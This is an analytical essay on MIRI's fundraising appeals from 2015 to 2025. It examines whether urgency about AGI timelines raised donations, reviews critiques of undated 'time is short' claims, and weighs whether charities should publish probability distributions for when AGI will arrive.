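| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | Over 259 | Donations encourage faster hiring |
| December 2025 | $6 million | $1,802,437, plus a $1.6 million match | About 350 | "The next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity" |

The totals for 2017, 2018 and 2019 include matching money. MIRI's own figures differ slightly in places. For 2018, the appeal gives 345 donors, while *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives 348.

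Ranking the appeals by urgency is a matter of judgment. One reasonable order, from most to least urgent, is 2025, summer 2015, 2017, 2016, winter 2015, 2018 and 2019. The rank correlation between this order and the total raised is 0.54, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A random order would match at least this well about 12% of the time. The 2018 appeal linked to Soares's "haste is essential" post. Counting the post as part of the appeal could move 2018 to the top and raise the correlation to 0.71, so the result depends heavily on how one reads a single appeal. These seven campaigns can't establish cause and effect, because too much else changed between them.

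The summer of 2015 is the best evidence that urgency helped. Soares (2015) called it "a critical moment in the field of AI" in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, a version of the appeal for the Effective Altruism Forum. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015) reported that the drive was its biggest until then. It raised almost twice the $340,000 that summer drives had averaged over the previous five years. That winter, when MIRI told donors that AI might be 50 years away, it raised 44% less than in the summer. But winter drives had averaged only $250,000, so this one also did much better than usual. Bostrom's book and Musk's gift had given Soares a reason to call the moment critical, but they had also drawn potential donors' attention to the subject, and those donors might have given more whatever he wrote.

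Deadlines had a clearer effect on donations than anything MIRI wrote about AI. Gifts in the final week of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser nearly doubled its total, according to *Post-fundraiser update* (2016). The fundraiser ended in October, so donors weren't just hurrying to give before the tax year closed. MIRI still missed its target by about $160,000 and guessed that many donors were waiting for the end of the year. Donors had closed the gap by 22 December. In 2025, 71% of direct donations arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day. Deadlines can persuade people to give sooner, but these figures don't show how many would have given later anyway.

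### The cryptocurrency boom of 2017

MIRI raised more than four times as much in December 2017 as in its 2016 drive. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that 66% of the money came in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin gave ether worth $763,970, Christian Calderon gave $367,575, and three professional poker players matched $300,000 of other people's donations. These three sums made up 57% of the total. The 75 donors who gave between $500 and $5,000 contributed $113,556 together.

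A year later, cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and only about 6% of the money came from people who held cryptocurrency. Their gifts had dropped from roughly $1.65 million to less than $60,000, slightly more than the drop in total donations. The number of donors hardly changed. Other gifts held up partly because MIRI joined more matching campaigns in 2018, so the comparison overstates how steady ordinary donors were. Even so, a change in MIRI's tone could explain little of the fall in the total.

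There is some evidence of wider enthusiasm in 2017, when MIRI said its timelines had shortened. That year, 745 contributors gave to MIRI, 38% more than in 2016. Excluding cryptocurrency, it raised about $3.4 million, 1.5 times its 2016 total. Much of that growth came from Open Philanthropy, whose contribution rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Other non-cryptocurrency contributions grew by roughly a fifth. Some contributors may have given because they read MIRI's April update or Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay, but others may have had more money or heard more about AI.

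### Why donations fell in 2019

In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, MIRI listed eight possible reasons for missing its $1 million goal. It did not list a less urgent appeal among them, and it said it didn't know how much each reason had mattered. Some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better ether price. MIRI also said that one to four large donors strongly affected the total each year, and that many of them gave only once or occasionally. In 2019, nobody gave more than $100,000.

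The loss of matching offers seems to be the main reason MIRI raised less in 2019 than in 2018. MIRI took part in three matching campaigns in 2018 but only one in 2019. Matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 total, including $229,000 from a drive sponsored by poker players, so donors gave about $600,000 directly. In 2019, Facebook matched $45,915, which leaves at most $555,000 from donors. Direct giving therefore fell by at least 7%, while the total fell by 37%. The loss of matching probably reduced direct giving somewhat too, because some people give only when somebody else will double the gift.

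MIRI's policy of keeping results private also discouraged donations. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy, or that they couldn't compare MIRI's work with other charities' without seeing more of it. Soares had defended the policy partly on the grounds that MIRI was in a hurry, so MIRI's sense of urgency probably cost it some donations.

MIRI's remaining suggestions had little to do with its own message. Changes to US tax law had affected when and how much people gave, and some supporters had left high-paying jobs to work on AI directly. Others may have thought MIRI had grown so much that an extra dollar would do less good.

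### "Now > later"

The last item on MIRI's list is the most direct link in the record between urgency and income. When supporters asked how much less a later donation would be worth, MIRI said it had "leaned towards a 'now > later' approach". MIRI thought this had plausibly led some people to give in 2017 and 2018 instead of waiting.

MIRI raised $350,697 less in 2019 than in 2018. Its advice could explain the whole gap if it led donors to give about $175,000 in 2018 that they would otherwise have given in 2019, because that money would have raised the 2018 total and lowered the 2019 total. MIRI didn't estimate how much money donors had moved, and the cryptocurrency boom would have made 2017 exceptional even without the advice.

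MIRI didn't say in the review why it had preferred early gifts. Short timelines would be one reason, but Soares's main reasons for wanting early money in 2015 didn't depend on when AGI would arrive, and MIRI could have kept citing them. Getting gifts earlier also doesn't necessarily increase the total over several years. If a donor gives $10,000 in 2018 instead of 2019, MIRI has an extra year to use the money but receives the same amount.

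MIRI gave this advice in answers to individual supporters, so people who asked when to give could have heard a more urgent case than the one in its 2018 and 2019 appeals. MIRI deserves credit for reporting the likely effect on its fundraising, which outsiders could not have worked out from the totals.

### Was 2025 MIRI's largest fundraiser?

MIRI called the December 2025 drive its largest ever, which is true if matching money counts. Donors gave $1,802,437 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, for a total of $3,402,437, against $2,504,625 in 2017. Prices rose by about 30% in between, so the 2017 total was worth about $3.3 million in 2025 money, slightly less than the 2025 total.

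Donors gave less directly in 2025 than in 2017. MIRI (2017) included the poker players' expected $300,000 match in its total for that year. Without the match, donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017, roughly $400,000 more than in 2025 even before adjusting for inflation.

Counting the 2025 match is reasonable because donations seem to have brought MIRI matching money that it would not otherwise have received. In the LessWrong discussion *Alexander Mueller's Shortform*, someone who worked part time for the matching fund said that any unmatched money would go back to Jaan Tallinn. But the fund had offered the $1.6 million before MIRI published the appeal, so that money isn't evidence of how persuasive the appeal was.

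The number of donors is more informative. MIRI attracted about 350, almost the same number as in 2017 and 2018, despite the publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which included interviews that millions of people watched. Of these donors, 195 were new and gave 38% of the direct donations, so MIRI had partly replaced its old supporters. Keeping the number steady may have been an achievement after such a long gap and a change of strategy, but there is no sign that the stronger public warnings greatly increased the number of donors.

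### What moved the largest funders?

The seven fundraisers raised about $9 million in total, including matching money. Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million, according to MIRI's April 2026 *Top Contributors* list. Whether urgency raised more money therefore depends more on what persuaded a handful of large funders than on the appeals.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in 2016. MIRI (2016) announced it soon after receiving $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist. Together, these two sources gave more than the 251 donors to that autumn's fundraiser. Open Philanthropy explained that it had asked its technical advisers and eight academics to review five of MIRI's recent results, and that one staff member had spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Their overall impression was that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor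 might have produced as much in one to three years.

Short timelines counted against MIRI in this review. The advisers strongly agreed that its main research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum because it might have misjudged the research, MIRI had drawn attention to alignment early, and a grant could bring more people and ideas into the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for their time on the review.

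However, Open Philanthropy had entered the field partly because of timelines. In its 2016 case for making AI risk a priority, it cited a "nontrivial probability" of transformative AI within 20 years. That timeline gave it a reason to fund AI safety soon, but also a reason to doubt that MIRI was the right organization to fund.

In October 2017, six months after MIRI announced its shorter timelines, Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years. The grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, doesn't mention timelines. The main reason it gives is that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large one would look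 like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It remained sceptical of the research as a whole.

Urgency may still have affected the amount indirectly. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, so if MIRI hired faster because it thought time was short, its budget would grow and so would Open Philanthropy's contribution.

The reasons for the later grants are harder to trace. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $2,652,500 in February 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020. For these grants, it asked a committee of staff and outside advisers how they would divide a fixed budget among several organizations, then averaged their answers. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy admitted to "high uncertainty" about how large such grants should be and warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. On the page for the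 2020 grant, it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Committee members may have been thinking about timelines, but Open Philanthropy's published reasons don't show it. The 2020 grant, the larger of the two, came only months after the 2019 appeal, which was the least urgent of the seven.

MIRI received two more large gifts in early 2026, after its most urgent appeal. An anonymous donor contacted MIRI in January and gave the $2.9 million needed to reach its $6 million goal. Soon afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the main funders of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million, more than all seven fundraisers had raised together. The anonymous donor was evidently responding to the fundraiser, but the shortfall may have motivated the gift as much as MIRI's argument did.

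MIRI gave no reason for Moskovitz's gift. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article from that November reporting his worry that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. That worry would be a natural reason to fund a charity that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and he could hold it without expecting AGI by any particular year.

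## Can a charity consistently say time is short without giving a date?

A charity can consistently say that time is short without giving a date if it means that the work may take longer than the time left. Such an appeal can still mislead donors, and its wording alone won't show whether it does.

### The case against undated urgency

A donor who reads that time is short will probably conclude that AGI is near and that the gift can't wait. If ten years then pass without AGI, the charity has nothing to retract, because it never named a year, and it can send the same appeal the next winter. Donors who expect AGI in five years and donors who expect it in fifty can both read the appeal as agreeing with them. A forecaster who says AGI will arrive by 2030 may look foolish in 2031, but the charity gets the donations that such a forecast would bring in without taking that risk.

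In July 2019, two years after leaving MIRI, Jessica Taylor made a closely related charge in a post whose title called short AI timelines a scam. She had answered forum readers' questions about timelines during MIRI's 2016 fundraiser. She complained that people in AI had reasons to make AGI sound close whatever the evidence was, though she didn't claim to be certain that it was more than 20 years away.

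She began with an unnamed AI organization that said AGI was probably coming within 20 years. It also said it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. When she described this to a colleague, he called it "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. An undated appeal is even harder to check, because outsiders can at least score a 20-year forecast after 20 years.

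Taylor thought the pressure started with money, because anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is possible soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Markram had named a year, so a date doesn't stop anyone from raising money on a bad forecast and only lets people see later that it was bad.

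Fear of rivals can have the same effect. In 1982, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build artificial intelligence. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department started its own large programme. Ten years later, when the Japanese project had fallen short of many of its goals, the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the threat to win government funding. Taylor had heard a similar argument in conversations about AI risk, that others would build AGI carelessly, so "we" had to build it first and discuss strategy in private.

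Secrecy then protects the belief from criticism, because people with short timelines can't show their reasons and those with long ones come under pressure not to argue. Taylor wrote that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from publishing on the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might speed up AI. She also thought AI researchers made criticism harder by asking critics for alternatives. A critic who offers one gives people another reason to expect AGI. When the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote about the limits of deep learning, several researchers replied that he had no solution of his own.

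Taylor blamed motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them. She did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying.

### How well did her argument hold up?

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments that "scam" was the wrong word for honest reports of biased reasoning. He also thought somebody could write an equally convincing essay about pressure towards long timelines, and other commenters offered arguments for one. Many AI researchers remembered the field losing its funding after earlier hype and regarded long timelines as the respectable view. The prominent deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had all said AGI was far away. A researcher who says that AGI is remote but narrower AI will be profitable gets most of the benefits of hype without having to defend a forecast.

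The evidence about Marcus turned out to be weak. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor had quoted, replied that she had left out the context and that he was much more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a correction but maintained that a norm against criticism can favour short timelines even if the people enforcing it don't believe in them. That is possible, but these exchanges don't show that it happened.

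The commenters therefore had the better argument about the field as a whole. Incentives pushed in both directions, and Taylor hadn't shown which were stronger. Her argument is stronger when applied to a charity that exists because AGI is dangerous. Alexander said most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, and gave this as a reason not to dwell on the biases of business. Another commenter answered that nonprofits have an even stronger incentive than companies to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because the danger makes people want their advice.

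Saying that time is short can also hurt a charity's chances of funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalled staff at Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like Ajeya Cotra's. Cotra's median for AGI was then about 30 years away, so if he is right, MIRI had a financial reason to argue from longer timelines than it believed. Yudkowsky was working from memory and asked readers to correct him.

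Yudkowsky had included "Oxford EAs" (effective altruists) among those with bad timelines. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI, and that half of the eight medians, including his own, were 2034 or very close to it. This shows that some influential people in Oxford had fairly short timelines, but Yudkowsky had asked for evidence that such people controlled grants, which Ord's reply did not provide.

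Events since 2019 have also made short timelines look more plausible than Taylor thought they were. One commenter came back six years later to say that, whatever their incentives, the people promoting AI had been right that others underrated it. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is within 20 years of Taylor's post. Taylor could still be right about the incentives, because people can reach a correct belief for bad reasons, but finding an incentive isn't enough to dismiss a forecast.

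### Short compared with what?

One defense of saying time is short without giving a date is that "short" compares the time left with the work still to do. A commenter on Taylor's post used the example of making breakfast. The coffee is due in 15 minutes and takes ten to make, so the cook can wait five minutes before starting it. The bread isn't due for an hour, but it is more urgent because the cook needs to preheat the oven now.

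Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the comparison has to use probabilities. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, as in the earlier tables, the probability that AGI arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/M), where M is the median number of years until arrival. The table applies this formula to a 15-year research project. Its last column shows the probability if the project starts five years late and so finishes 20 years from now.

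| Median time to AGI | AGI arrives within five years | AGI arrives before the work is done | AGI arrives first if work starts five years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| 40 years | 8% | 23% | 29% |
| 150 years | 2% | 7% | 9% |

A charity with a 20-year median for AGI sees a 16% chance that AGI will arrive within five years and a 41% chance that it will arrive before the charity's work is done. It can honestly say both that AGI is probably not imminent and that time is short. Doubling the median to 40 years lowers the 41% to 23%, which is still a serious risk if the result could be a catastrophe. Both medians support much the same advice about starting the work, so the charity can make its appeal without choosing between them.

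Saying that time is short does rule out some forecasts. With a median of 150 years, the 15-year project is 93% likely to finish in time, and the claim becomes hard to justify. The shape of the distribution matters too. A forecaster who was certain that AGI would arrive between 16 and 24 years from now could have a median of 20 years and still be sure that a 15-year project would finish in time if it started now. To defend the claim, a charity needs a rough probability that AGI will arrive before the work is done, and if it has never tried to estimate one, it has no basis for saying that time is short.

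There is also the reason Taylor gave in 2016 for preparing for early dates, which is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He multiplied three ratios, using the median guess of several colleagues for each:

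- An early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as a later one.
- Present-day work would be about 1.5 times as well targeted if AI came early, because researchers can see more clearly what a nearby problem needs.
- The later problem would receive about ten times as much work in total before anyone needed the solution, so an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about ten times as much.

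The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, in favour of the early scenario. But this assumes that work done today attracts no further work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work on each problem grows exponentially, so early work leads to more work later. The later scenario then came out about 1.5 times as valuable. He deliberately made the models err in different directions, and his colleagues' guesses varied enough to reverse the answer.

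Others doubt that early scenarios deserve extra weight. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that the default chance of avoiding an AI takeover also varies with timelines, and that institutions may respond better if AI arrives later and more gradually. A future that is more likely to go well by default may be worth more effort to improve.

If AI arrives within 70 years, the median ratio from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues implies about an 18% chance that it arrives early. A charity that agreed with them and followed the first model would appear from its plans to expect AGI soon.

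### Why give now and not in five years?

The figures for a 15-year project are a reason for someone to start early, but they don't yet show that a particular donor should give this winter. Suppose the project needs 150 person-years of work. Ten people could do it in 15 years, but if people can work on it separately, a donor could wait ten years and then pay thirty people to do it in five. The work would finish in the same year either way, with the same 41% chance that AGI had arrived first, and the donor who waited would have had ten years to learn whether the project was any good.

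The charity needs another premise to get from "start early" to "give now". It can argue that the work has to happen in sequence, as Soares did in 2018, or that early money does more good, for example by attracting other people and funders. Soares made the second kind of argument when he said he would rather have $10 million in 2015 than $20 million in 2020.

Ord examined both premises in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. People can't see clearly what a distant problem will require, so early research may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or be work that somebody else would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

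Other work is more useful when done early. It is better to discover a wrong turn sooner, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could very well yield a hundred hours of work later. He accepted that some research has to happen in sequence, but he was least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

If Ord is right, a charity that wants to grow the field or change public opinion has a better case for asking donors to give now than one that wants to do research, unless the research has unusually many steps that must be done in order. When he wrote, median survey estimates for the arrival of human-level AI were around 2040 to 2050. A shorter timeline weakens his reason for delaying research, because the problem is closer, and also leaves less time for growth to produce results.

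Donors can spread their giving over time instead of giving everything now or everything later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well, and it produces a schedule of how much to spend each year on research and on influence. An appeal based on lead time can support giving something every year without showing that this year is special.

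### When would an undated appeal be misleading?

An undated appeal is misleading if it leads donors to expect AGI earlier or later than the people who sign it privately do. Leaders who think AGI is 60 years away mislead donors if they let them infer ten, as do leaders who think it is five years away but stress that it could take a century.

The best evidence of when a charity expected AGI would be internal polls, private messages from the time, and what the same people told other audiences. Its plans would be weaker evidence. Somebody would also have to find out what donors had understood, which the charity could do cheaply by asking a sample of them when they thought it expected AGI.

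Taylor's insider account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes a conference in early 2017 where another attendee joked about a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away, and she wrote that the trend reached the leaders of MIRI and CFAR. She said people tried hard to convince her that AGI was probably coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI. She also said people had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, for the reason she had given in 2019.

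Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but had misunderstood him in some of the conversations she described. His examples concerned a plan for using advanced AI and the meaning of some of Yudkowsky's tweets. He did not say in that reply whether he disputed her account of timelines. Taylor heard these statements first-hand, but she was recalling them several years later, and she gave no probabilities for any of the leaders.

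An appeal is also misleading if its urgency depends on how badly the charity needs money. An outsider could test this by comparing the wording of appeals with the charity's reserves over many years, allowing for news about AI, which could change both. A long break in fundraising, like MIRI's, makes this easier. The best comparison would be between two years when AI progressed at a similar rate but the charity's finances were very different. Early drafts of an appeal would also help, because they would show whether a fundraiser had added "time is short" to a researcher's text.

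Becoming an advocacy group strengthens the temptation. In the discussion of Taylor's account, one commenter complained that MIRI couldn't decide whether it was doing advocacy or research. An advocate wants people to think the problem is extremely hard and needs more money, while a researcher tries to make it easy. Another commenter replied that MIRI was plainly a research organization, since it had said almost nothing in public for four years. MIRI has since made public communication a central part of its work, so the complaint is more relevant now.

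An appeal is misleading if a charity presents it as a conclusion from evidence but no evidence would make the charity soften it. A lead-time claim should become weaker if AGI looks further away or the work turns out to be easier than expected. A charity could say in advance what would change its message. For example, it could commit to telling donors that the work has become less urgent if progress on long tasks stalls for five years, or if researchers solve a named problem ahead of schedule.

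If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the median stays the same distance away until AGI arrives, so a charity could honestly say "about 20 years" in both 2015 and 2025. But nobody knows the yearly chance, and years without AGI are some evidence that it is low. A donor who began by thinking medians of 20 and 150 years equally likely should give the 20-year median a 43% chance of being right after ten years without AGI, and 29% after thirty. Years without AGI should therefore make an appeal less urgent, but slowly, and visible progress in AI could easily outweigh this evidence.

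Past changes of mind are useful evidence here, especially if they went in both directions. Taylor recalled someone who noticed that his timelines only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole adjustment at once. That was sensible if he expected the trend to continue, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next change should already have made it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for short timelines, has moved his dates later since 2023, while the more cautious Ege Erdil has moved his earlier, so it would be unfair to accuse either of ignoring the evidence.

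### Should appeals include a distribution?

The obvious remedy is for a charity to publish, with each appeal, how likely it thinks AGI is to arrive by various years. Donors could then judge the lead-time argument, and critics could compare each year's figures with the last. Three dates would be enough, such as the years by which the signer thinks AGI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving.

Publishing the figures would also partly address Taylor's complaint about secrecy. A commenter on her post suggested that someone with private reasons for a forecast could publish the distribution and say how much of it rested on arguments they wouldn't share. Outsiders still couldn't check those arguments, but they would know how much the forecast depended on them.

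The most common objection is that numbers look more precise than they are, which is one of the reasons Yudkowsky gives for refusing to give them. Many news outlets, for example, treated the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues, as a prediction. In Kokotajlo's more recent distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord, who discussed common mistakes about timelines with Wiblin (2026), has warned that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

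This is a good argument against publishing a single year, but it is weaker against publishing a range. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. Readers are unlikely to mistake that for a precise prediction, though some may find it useless. In a discussion of how to present such figures, one reader said that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he talked to. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. A charity could put a sentence like that in its appeal and link to the full distribution.

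If staff disagree too much to settle on one distribution, a charity can list their individual medians. The medians in Ord's 2017 exercise were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, a spread of 55 years among eight colleagues. Such a list fits on one line, and a donor learns far more from it than from "we are uncertain". The participants drew their curves without seeing one another's, which reduced the pressure to agree. MIRI published similar figures from its own researchers in its January 2024 update, so disagreement doesn't prevent it from doing so again.

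Publishing dates might also encourage a race to build AGI. If a group that fears AGI says it is probably ten years away, investors and governments may conclude it is within reach and spend more on it. This worry was reasonable in 2017, when few prominent people were naming dates, but it is much weaker now that AI companies advertise short timelines. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A charity's wider and later range would hardly make anyone race harder. Technical reasons for expecting AGI soon are a different matter, but a charity can keep those private while publishing its dates.

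A less obvious drawback is that if donors give more when the median estimate is close, a charity that publishes one with every appeal has a reason to give an earlier one. Markram's forecast shows that a precise date can still be far too hopeful. The charity could guard against this incentive by polling its staff on the same day every year, whether or not it was raising money, and quoting the latest result in its next appeal.

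Even with a date for AGI, donors would need to know how long the charity's work will take. On a 20-year median, AGI has a 41% chance of arriving before a 15-year project is finished but only a 16% chance of arriving before a five-year one is. A useful appeal would therefore give both estimates in a sentence such as "Our researchers' medians for AGI range from 2029 to 2060, half of them before 2036, and we think this work will take at least ten years." Donors who disagreed would then know which estimate to dispute.
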